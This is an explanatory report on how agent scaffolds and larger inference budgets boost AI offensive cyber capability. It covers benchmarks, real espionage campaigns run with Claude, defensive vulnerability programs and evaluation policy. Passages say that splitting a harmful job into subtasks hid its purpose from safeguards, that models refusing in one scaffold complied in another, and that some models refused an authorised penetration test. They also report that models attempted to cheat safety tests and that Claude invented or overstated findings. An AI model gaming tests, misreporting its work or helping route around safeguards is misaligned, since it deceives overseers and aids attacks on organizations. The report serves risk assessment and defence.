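The team was more than four times as likely as the single agent to succeed on one attempt, but only twice as likely to succeed at least once in five, so repeated attempts made up for part of the single agent's disadvantage. Without direction, the specialists did worse than the single agent, so having more agents was not enough. Part of the gain also came from the extra information in the documents rather than from dividing the work. The test had only 14 flaws, so the five-attempt success rates of 42% and 21% probably represent six flaws against three.

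The comparison did not control for compute. In one recorded run, the team called three specialists three times each, so a single team attempt included nine shorter attempts by specialists. A team run cost $4.39 on average, compared with $3.52 for the earlier single agent when it was given a description of the flaw. The difference in spending may therefore have been modest, but the single agent had an easier job because it knew which flaw to exploit. Two weaker models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B, failed to exploit any of the flaws even with the scaffold.

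### What a small budget can add

Wei and colleagues asked how much an attacker could improve an agent with a little computation and no outside help. They tested the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a hidden string called a flag. The main test had 36 challenges from a high-school competition.

Three of the five methods tested use computation during the attack: making more attempts, allowing more steps per attempt, and having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure. The other two use it beforehand, either to have the model redesign its own workflow or to train it on its own successful runs. Training changes the model rather than the scaffold.

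To estimate success in k attempts, Wei and colleagues ran each challenge 12 times and counted the successes, c:

pass@k = 1 − C(12 − c, k) / C(12, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen runs failed. If three of the 12 runs succeed, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − 126/792, or about 84%. This formula doesn't work when the model rewrites its instructions, because each attempt then depends on the previous failure. In that case, the researchers counted the challenges the agent had solved after k rounds.

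The baseline agent succeeded on 58% of single attempts. The researchers could raise this to above 81% with eight hours on one H100 processor, which cost less than $36. Rewriting the instructions after failures worked better than simply trying again.

All five methods had the same compute limit, but the baseline was one ordinary attempt, so the 40% measures how much a small budget can add, not how much better a clever scaffold is than a plain one with equal compute. Most of the gain also required targets that the attacker could reset. When only the first attempt counted, the main options were longer attempts and preparation, and preparation required practice challenges and more compute. Training on only 33 successful runs improved the agent on new challenges. Longer training raised first-attempt success on the practice set but made the attempts less varied, so extra attempts helped less.

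### Giving orders instead of writing commands

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that must pass through several machines. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each, all with publicly known kinds of weakness. In the baseline, the model wrote low-level commands, guided by a prompt from a security expert. It often pursued irrelevant tasks or got the commands wrong, and its context filled up with output.

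Incalmo separates planning from execution. The model chooses one of five kinds of high-level task, such as scanning part of the network, and ordinary programs written by experts carry it out. Other software tracks what the agent has discovered and which machines it controls, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct this from a long history.

Both systems ran Claude Sonnet 4, with five attempts per network and 75 minutes per attempt:

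| Result | Incalmo | Model writing commands |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with at least one important target reached in five attempts | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Networks with a success in every attempt | 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Networks with every important target reached | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The model and the time limit were the same, but the number of tokens differed. Tokens alone are unlikely to explain a difference in results this large, and no attempt with Incalmo cost more than about $15. The researchers also tested the system with parts removed on ten of the networks. Without the high-level tasks, Incalmo failed on all ten networks with each of ten models. Without access to the records, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

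Much of the expertise was in Incalmo's programs. When Singer and colleagues replaced all of them with agents running Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed on all three networks in that test, although each agent had only ten turns per task. The system sometimes still succeeded when they replaced only one program. Caldera, an existing attack-simulation program with more than 1,000 built-in actions but no language model, also made little progress on these networks. Incalmo's advantage came from combining a model that could adapt a plan with programs that could carry it out reliably.

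### Agents and human testers on a live network

A penetration test is an authorised attack to find weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several agents test a university network with about 8,000 machines. Their scaffold, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that can start any number of subagents and writes instructions for each. A separate verifier checks whether reported flaws are relevant and reproducible. ARTEMIS also keeps notes and a task list, and periodically summarises its progress and starts again with a clear context.

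The score rewarded flaws that were technically difficult or serious:

| Participant | Flaws reported | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, Claude Sonnet 4 subagents and a mix of supervisor models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

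The stronger version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, and the GPT-5 version beat five. Claude Code and another scaffold, MAPTA, found nothing because their models refused the task. The same models didn't refuse in ARTEMIS, so a model that refuses a task in one scaffold may still do it in another.

The researchers counted the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run. Codex and CyAgent couldn't keep working that long, so the researchers let them run until they stopped, which Codex did within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours. Part of what ARTEMIS added was therefore the ability to keep working, and the experiment can't show how ARTEMIS would compare with several fresh Codex runs at the same total cost. The full 16-hour ARTEMIS runs cost $291 for the GPT-5 version and $944 for the other.

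ARTEMIS showed no clear advantage on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. With GPT-5 it solved 48.6%, compared with 45.9% for CyAgent, and Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. A challenge on a single machine has one target and a clear end, whereas on the university network an agent had to choose which of thousands of machines to investigate. ARTEMIS could start a subagent on each promising machine without abandoning the rest.

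Choosing where to look was still ARTEMIS's main weakness. When the researchers gave it hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed, it found each at least once. It also struggled with programs that required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found one serious flaw behind such an interface, while ARTEMIS reported minor problems on the same system and moved on.

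### Larger token budgets

AISI and the AI security company Irregular tested how much further models get when they can work for longer. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction. Its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token limit doubled. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, attempts cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

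Under this pattern, early gains take fewer tokens than later ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the budget, each adding an average of about 5.4 percentage points. At the same rate, raising success from 30% to 50% would take about 13 times as many tokens, or roughly 650 million.

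The best token budget for finding a model's limits may be larger than the most economical one. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

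Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones with the same type of scaffold. Before November 2025, many models stopped making progress early because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from failures. More recent models could use 10 to 50 times the usual budget productively. Larger budgets don't always help this much, as METR's software tests with Claude Opus 4.5 showed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench kept rising with spending, but that in defensive investigations of security logs the strongest models were close to their best after about 20 tool calls.

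### Multi-stage simulated attacks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an agent must carry out an entire attack without human help. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for The Last Ones and a second range, Cooling Tower, for agents given up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planned attack route.

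| Range | Model | Attempts that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All completed runs |

GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs on Zero Energy (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, but the public versions may refuse to do it.

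Models improved quickly on these ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and by December two models could reliably complete a much harder attack. The Mythos Preview results in the table come from a later version of the same model. No earlier version or other model had completed Cooling Tower at the time.

A model that fails may lack a particular hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan on track. AISI can't tell from the results which of these caused the failure. On The Last Ones, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, even though both had the same limit of 100 million tokens.

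### How much is scaffold and how much is model?

The studies from 2024 and 2025 show that the scaffold can determine whether an attack succeeds. In Incalmo, small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded on nine of ten networks, while larger models that wrote their own commands succeeded on two. The effect of changing the model also depends on the scaffold. Replacing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4 added only 4 points to CyAgent's score on the university network. A similar change in ARTEMIS added 42 points, although that version also used a mix of other models as supervisors, and each version ran only once.

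The more recent results suggest that the improvement comes from the model. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens under the same type of scaffold, and Mythos Preview improved between checkpoints. But AISI says it can't precisely separate the contributions of model and scaffold. None of these studies compared old and new models in both plain and elaborate hacking scaffolds.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and reached different conclusions about its ability to exploit flaws and its ability to find them. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index partly reflects the testers' methods, because the benchmarks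 use different budgets and some count a success if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts works. Still, a lead this large across so many tests is good evidence that the model itself is better.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But spending also rose sharply, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview to secure important software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget, since many agents can search different code in parallel. In curl, a code library that people and other AI tools had already examined closely, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that weren't real.

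An agent that is better at exploiting flaws can still be more useful for finding them. If it can build a working exploit, it can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which spares people much of the work of sorting through false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason Cloudflare and the maintainers of curl saw few false reports from Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws may be this accuracy and its better judgment of which flaws are serious.

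### The limits of simulated targets

A real company may detect an attack and shut it down. Singer and colleagues had no defenders in their networks. AISI's earlier ranges were small networks without active defence, where the agent started with access and was not penalised for setting off alerts. Zero Energy is a harder test, but it had no security team either, and Thesis9 reports that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

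The university network was real, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved some actions they would normally have blocked. The human testers also had at most ten hours of active work, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks. This probably disadvantaged testers who would have found more flaws with more time.

A scaffold can also suit one set of targets too closely. Incalmo, which succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks its designers built, found no flaws on the university network. Lin and colleagues say it stalled early because its list of tasks was too rigid. They ran it with GPT-5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4, but the different environment is a more likely explanation than the choice of model, because Incalmo had worked with a wide range of models on the simulated networks.

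Some successes may not show the skill a test is meant to measure. Solutions to many capture-the-flag challenges are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Models also look for shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models attempted to break the rules of AISI's cyber tests in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. A real attacker isn't bound by those rules, but a shortcut that depends on how the testers built the simulation would be useless elsewhere.

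Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. To compare models over time, AISI uses a simple scaffold and limits its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens. Under these conditions, it estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Without the token limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate this length. Even on its ranges, where it allowed 100 million tokens, AISI expected a larger budget would have taken the models further.

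## What follows for real attacks, defence and risk assessment?

Since 2025, hackers have used scaffolds with subagents against dozens of real organizations, although people still chose the targets and built the systems. Defenders use similar scaffolds to find flaws in software much faster than maintainers can fix them. The main difficulty for risk assessment is that someone may build a better scaffold after a model's release, so a safety test can miss what the model will later be able to do.

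### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirms "a handful" of successful intrusions. The group's scaffold used Claude as an orchestrator with subagents, and it kept records so that work could resume after a break. Most of its tools were ordinary open-source security programs. Splitting a harmful job into smaller tasks can hide its purpose from a model's safeguards.

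Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the main escalations (moving from exploring a system to attacking it, and using stolen credentials to go further), and decided what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

These figures are weak evidence of whose contribution mattered most, because Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, and an agent in a loop makes far more requests than a person does. According to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the scaffold was the hardest part and that people did it. He thought the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about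 ten people.

Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations look for signs of the same attacker. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that defenders therefore couldn't tell whether they had been victims too, though Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with its partners. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had intervened.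 Anthropic could see the hackers' use of Claude directly, so its account is good evidence that they used it to run attacks, but the 80% to 90% figure is the company's own estimate, and outsiders had little evidence to check it against.

### Attacks in 2026

The best-documented case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organizations, mainly Ukrainian and European government bodies and companies in the drone industry. The group used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It took mail from at least eight organizations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Its agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware, and revised the malware when they had. The operators intervened mainly to refine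 the written procedures that the agents followed.

This case is easier to check than the 2025 campaign because Anthropic published indicators of compromise and Microsoft had already described part of the operation in July.

A second group, whose members spoke Chinese and included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organizations. It used a lead agent that divided the work among many parallel subagents, and saved notes so later sessions could continue. Anthropic says this way of working has spread from state-sponsored groups to criminals and lone activists, partly because anyone can download scaffolds that do much of the same work. Anthropic found no hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which have additional safeguards, so the attackers used weaker models.

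Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the threat the user posed, how much the model had helped and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Most users still wanted help with preparation. About 69% used the model to help develop attack tools, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network.

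The group behind the 2025 campaign got the highest possible score, 100, although it used only 30 of the attack techniques that the researchers tracked, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users did. Guru and colleagues conclude that scaffolding will increasingly separate the most dangerous attackers from the rest. That is plausible, but their main evidence is this one group. They also studied only accounts they had enough information about, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

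### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year competition for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of these flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for flaws of this kind. On average, they took 45 minutes to submit a patch.

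The cost was about $152 per successful task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts proving a flaw, patching it, assessing a bug report and linking related results as separate tasks, so this is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $6,600 for each planted flaw found, although seven teams were searching the same code and the money also paid for their other work.

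The designs differed widely. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winner, Team Atlanta, combined several independent methods of finding flaws with eight patching agents. Trail of Bits, which came second, broke the work into well-defined steps and avoided expensive reasoning models. In five of the seven systems, language models looked for suspicious code and wrote inputs to trigger a fault, while conventional software tried huge numbers of altered inputs to make the program crash. Each supplied the other with useful inputs, and both could use a crash as reliable confirmation that an input had triggered a fault.

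The organizers provided ready-made ways to run and test the programs, which made the task easier than starting from unfamiliar software. But the systems have since been useful outside the competition. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 more flaws by March 2026, when a follow-up programme ended.

### Project Glasswing

Finding flaws is now the easier part of the job. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its strongest models to secure their software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

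| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The stages do not form a single sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review.

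The security company VulnCheck counts far fewer fixes. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck's 217 includes only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. About 4% of the reported flaws had a fix by VulnCheck's count, or 12% by Anthropic's.

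The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives the dashboard's September total as 421, so Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 over about the same period. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Some of these companies are fixing more than before. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual.

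Human review is the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had manually reviewed about 6,000 findings in six months. At that rate, reviewing the 31,590 that no outside firm had reviewed by November would take more than two and a half years. Anthropic now lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves, which moves much of this work to them.

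The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but this includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, assessed 34 reports from a later batch. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed only six, all of low severity. Curl is unusually well examined, so other projects may have more real flaws left to find. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. Garrity found that it rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings.

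### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else and get users to install it. Agents have sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them or getting the fixes installed. A published patch can help attackers, because it shows them what to exploit on machines that don't have it yet. Anthropic found criminals racing to attack such machines before they were patched. It also found some running their agents on stolen AI accounts, which left the victims to pay for the computation.

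Anthropic argues that the Russian group's case shows the burden shifting to defenders. In the past, when defenders detected malware, the people behind it had to spend time building new tools. If agents can do that work automatically, each detection may protect defenders for less time.

Defenders also have advantages. They can run agents on their own source code as often as they like before releasing it, whereas attackers risk alerting the owner each time they try to break into a live system. One fix in a widely used library can protect everyone who installs it. The AI Cyber Challenge suggests that agents can do some of the repair work, although maintainers still have to decide whether to trust a patch.

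AI companies can give defenders early access to strong models. They can also watch for misuse, which is how Anthropic caught these groups, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines avoids that monitoring. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd that state-sponsored hackers had used Claude when they could have built something in-house.

By November, VulnCheck had identified 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but exploitation would also be rare if the programme had succeeded and maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers learned about them.

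Nobody has measured the overall effect, but for now the benefits probably depend on how quickly an organization can act. A large software company that can test and distribute patches within days may become safer, while a hospital with old equipment or a volunteer with hundreds of unread reports may become more exposed.

### Testing for scaffolds that don't exist yet

A safety test uses the scaffolds available at the time, but attackers can keep improving theirs after the model's release. A weak test scaffold can also make a dangerous model look safe. Without Incalmo, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 would have seemed almost unable to attack the simulated networks.

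The most direct remedy is stronger elicitation, which means trying harder to bring out everything the model can do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, including suitable scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and inference compute. They also agree to match what realistic attackers could do and the scaffolds and tools they expect ordinary users to have.

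Developers' frameworks contain similar commitments. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests with the best available scaffolds, the most capable settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required testers to allow for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says the company seeks to give models appropriate scaffolding in tests. All three leave the developer to judge what is appropriate or realistic, so two companies could follow the same rules and still test very differently.

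Larger token budgets are part of elicitation, but no evaluator can try every budget an attacker might afford. A safety margin can partly make up for this. Suppose evaluators consider a model dangerous if it completes a certain attack in half of its attempts, and they test it with 50 million tokens per attempt. In the example from the UK's AI Security Institute, each doubling of the budget added about 5.4 percentage points. An attacker with 16 times the budget, or four doublings, might have a success rate about 22 points higher, so the evaluators should act when the model scores 28%.

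This calculation covers only the budget, and a better scaffold could add more. It also assumes that the pattern continues beyond the tested range. The EU code asks companies to set a margin that allows for both weak elicitation and improvements after the assessment, but it gives no formula. Because gains from scaffolds are uneven, it is hard to see how one formula could work for every model and task.

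Retesting shortens the period the margin has to cover. Under the EU code, companies update their safety reports when a change undermines their earlier conclusions, for example when a model gets new tools or more inference compute. They normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. Anthropic's 2024 policy also required a new full assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, even without a large increase in training compute.

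Retesting is most useful when the developer can still act on the result. A company that hosts a model can add safeguards or withdraw access, but a developer that releases a model's weights can't recall them once people have downloaded them. Open-weight models therefore need a larger safety margin before release.

### Why training-compute thresholds miss these gains

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need the most scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. Both totals include fine-tuning but not the computation needed to run the finished model.

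A scaffold can improve a model without changing either total. If a technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some task, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations can match one trained with 10²⁵ on that task while remaining far below the EU's threshold. Because the threshold stays the same as scaffolds improve, a model that was fairly harmless when its developer trained it could become more dangerous without crossing it.

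Counting inference compute as well would not solve the problem. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. If the agents on the Navier–Stokes problem used a model with 100 billion active parameters, their 130 billion output tokens would have taken about:

2 × 10¹¹ × 1.3 × 10¹¹ = 2.6 × 10²² operations

That is 0.3% of the EU threshold. Input tokens would raise this figure, but a run can still achieve a great deal while barely adding to the total.

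Compute thresholds are still useful because a developer can estimate training compute before a model exists, whereas its capabilities can only be tested afterwards. The EU can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include its autonomy and the tools it has access to. Training compute is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but a model below the threshold isn't necessarily safe.

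### Protecting scaffolds

Developers guard a model's weights because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Gundlach and colleagues argue that scaffolds may need similar protection, since a good one can add a great deal of capability. If a company has tuned a scaffold closely to its own model, a thief needs both to get the full benefit. Losing a scaffold that works well with any model is more dangerous, because it could improve many models.

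Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code on March 31, 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) explains that a public software package included a file that revealed the original code. Within hours, people had copied all of it to several public repositories. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the leak contained more than 500,000 lines, including the agent architecture, the connections to tools and the logic for carrying out tasks. Anthropic blamed human error and said the leak was not a security breach.

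The leak made Claude Code's design easier to study and adapt to other models. It gave attackers less than a theft of the model would have, because it did not include Claude's weights and customers could already use Claude Code. It is unclear how much the leak helped anyone, especially since simple open-source scaffolds already do well on many coding tasks.

Protecting scaffolds from theft probably matters more when they contain rare expertise, such as reliable programs for carrying out attacks. Scaffolds are hard to keep secret because they are often small enough to copy in seconds, and a company that sells one may have to put much of it on customers' computers. Gundlach and colleagues suggest making a scaffold depend on outside services that only the developer or other legitimate organizations can use. A stolen copy would then lack some of the parts it needs to work.
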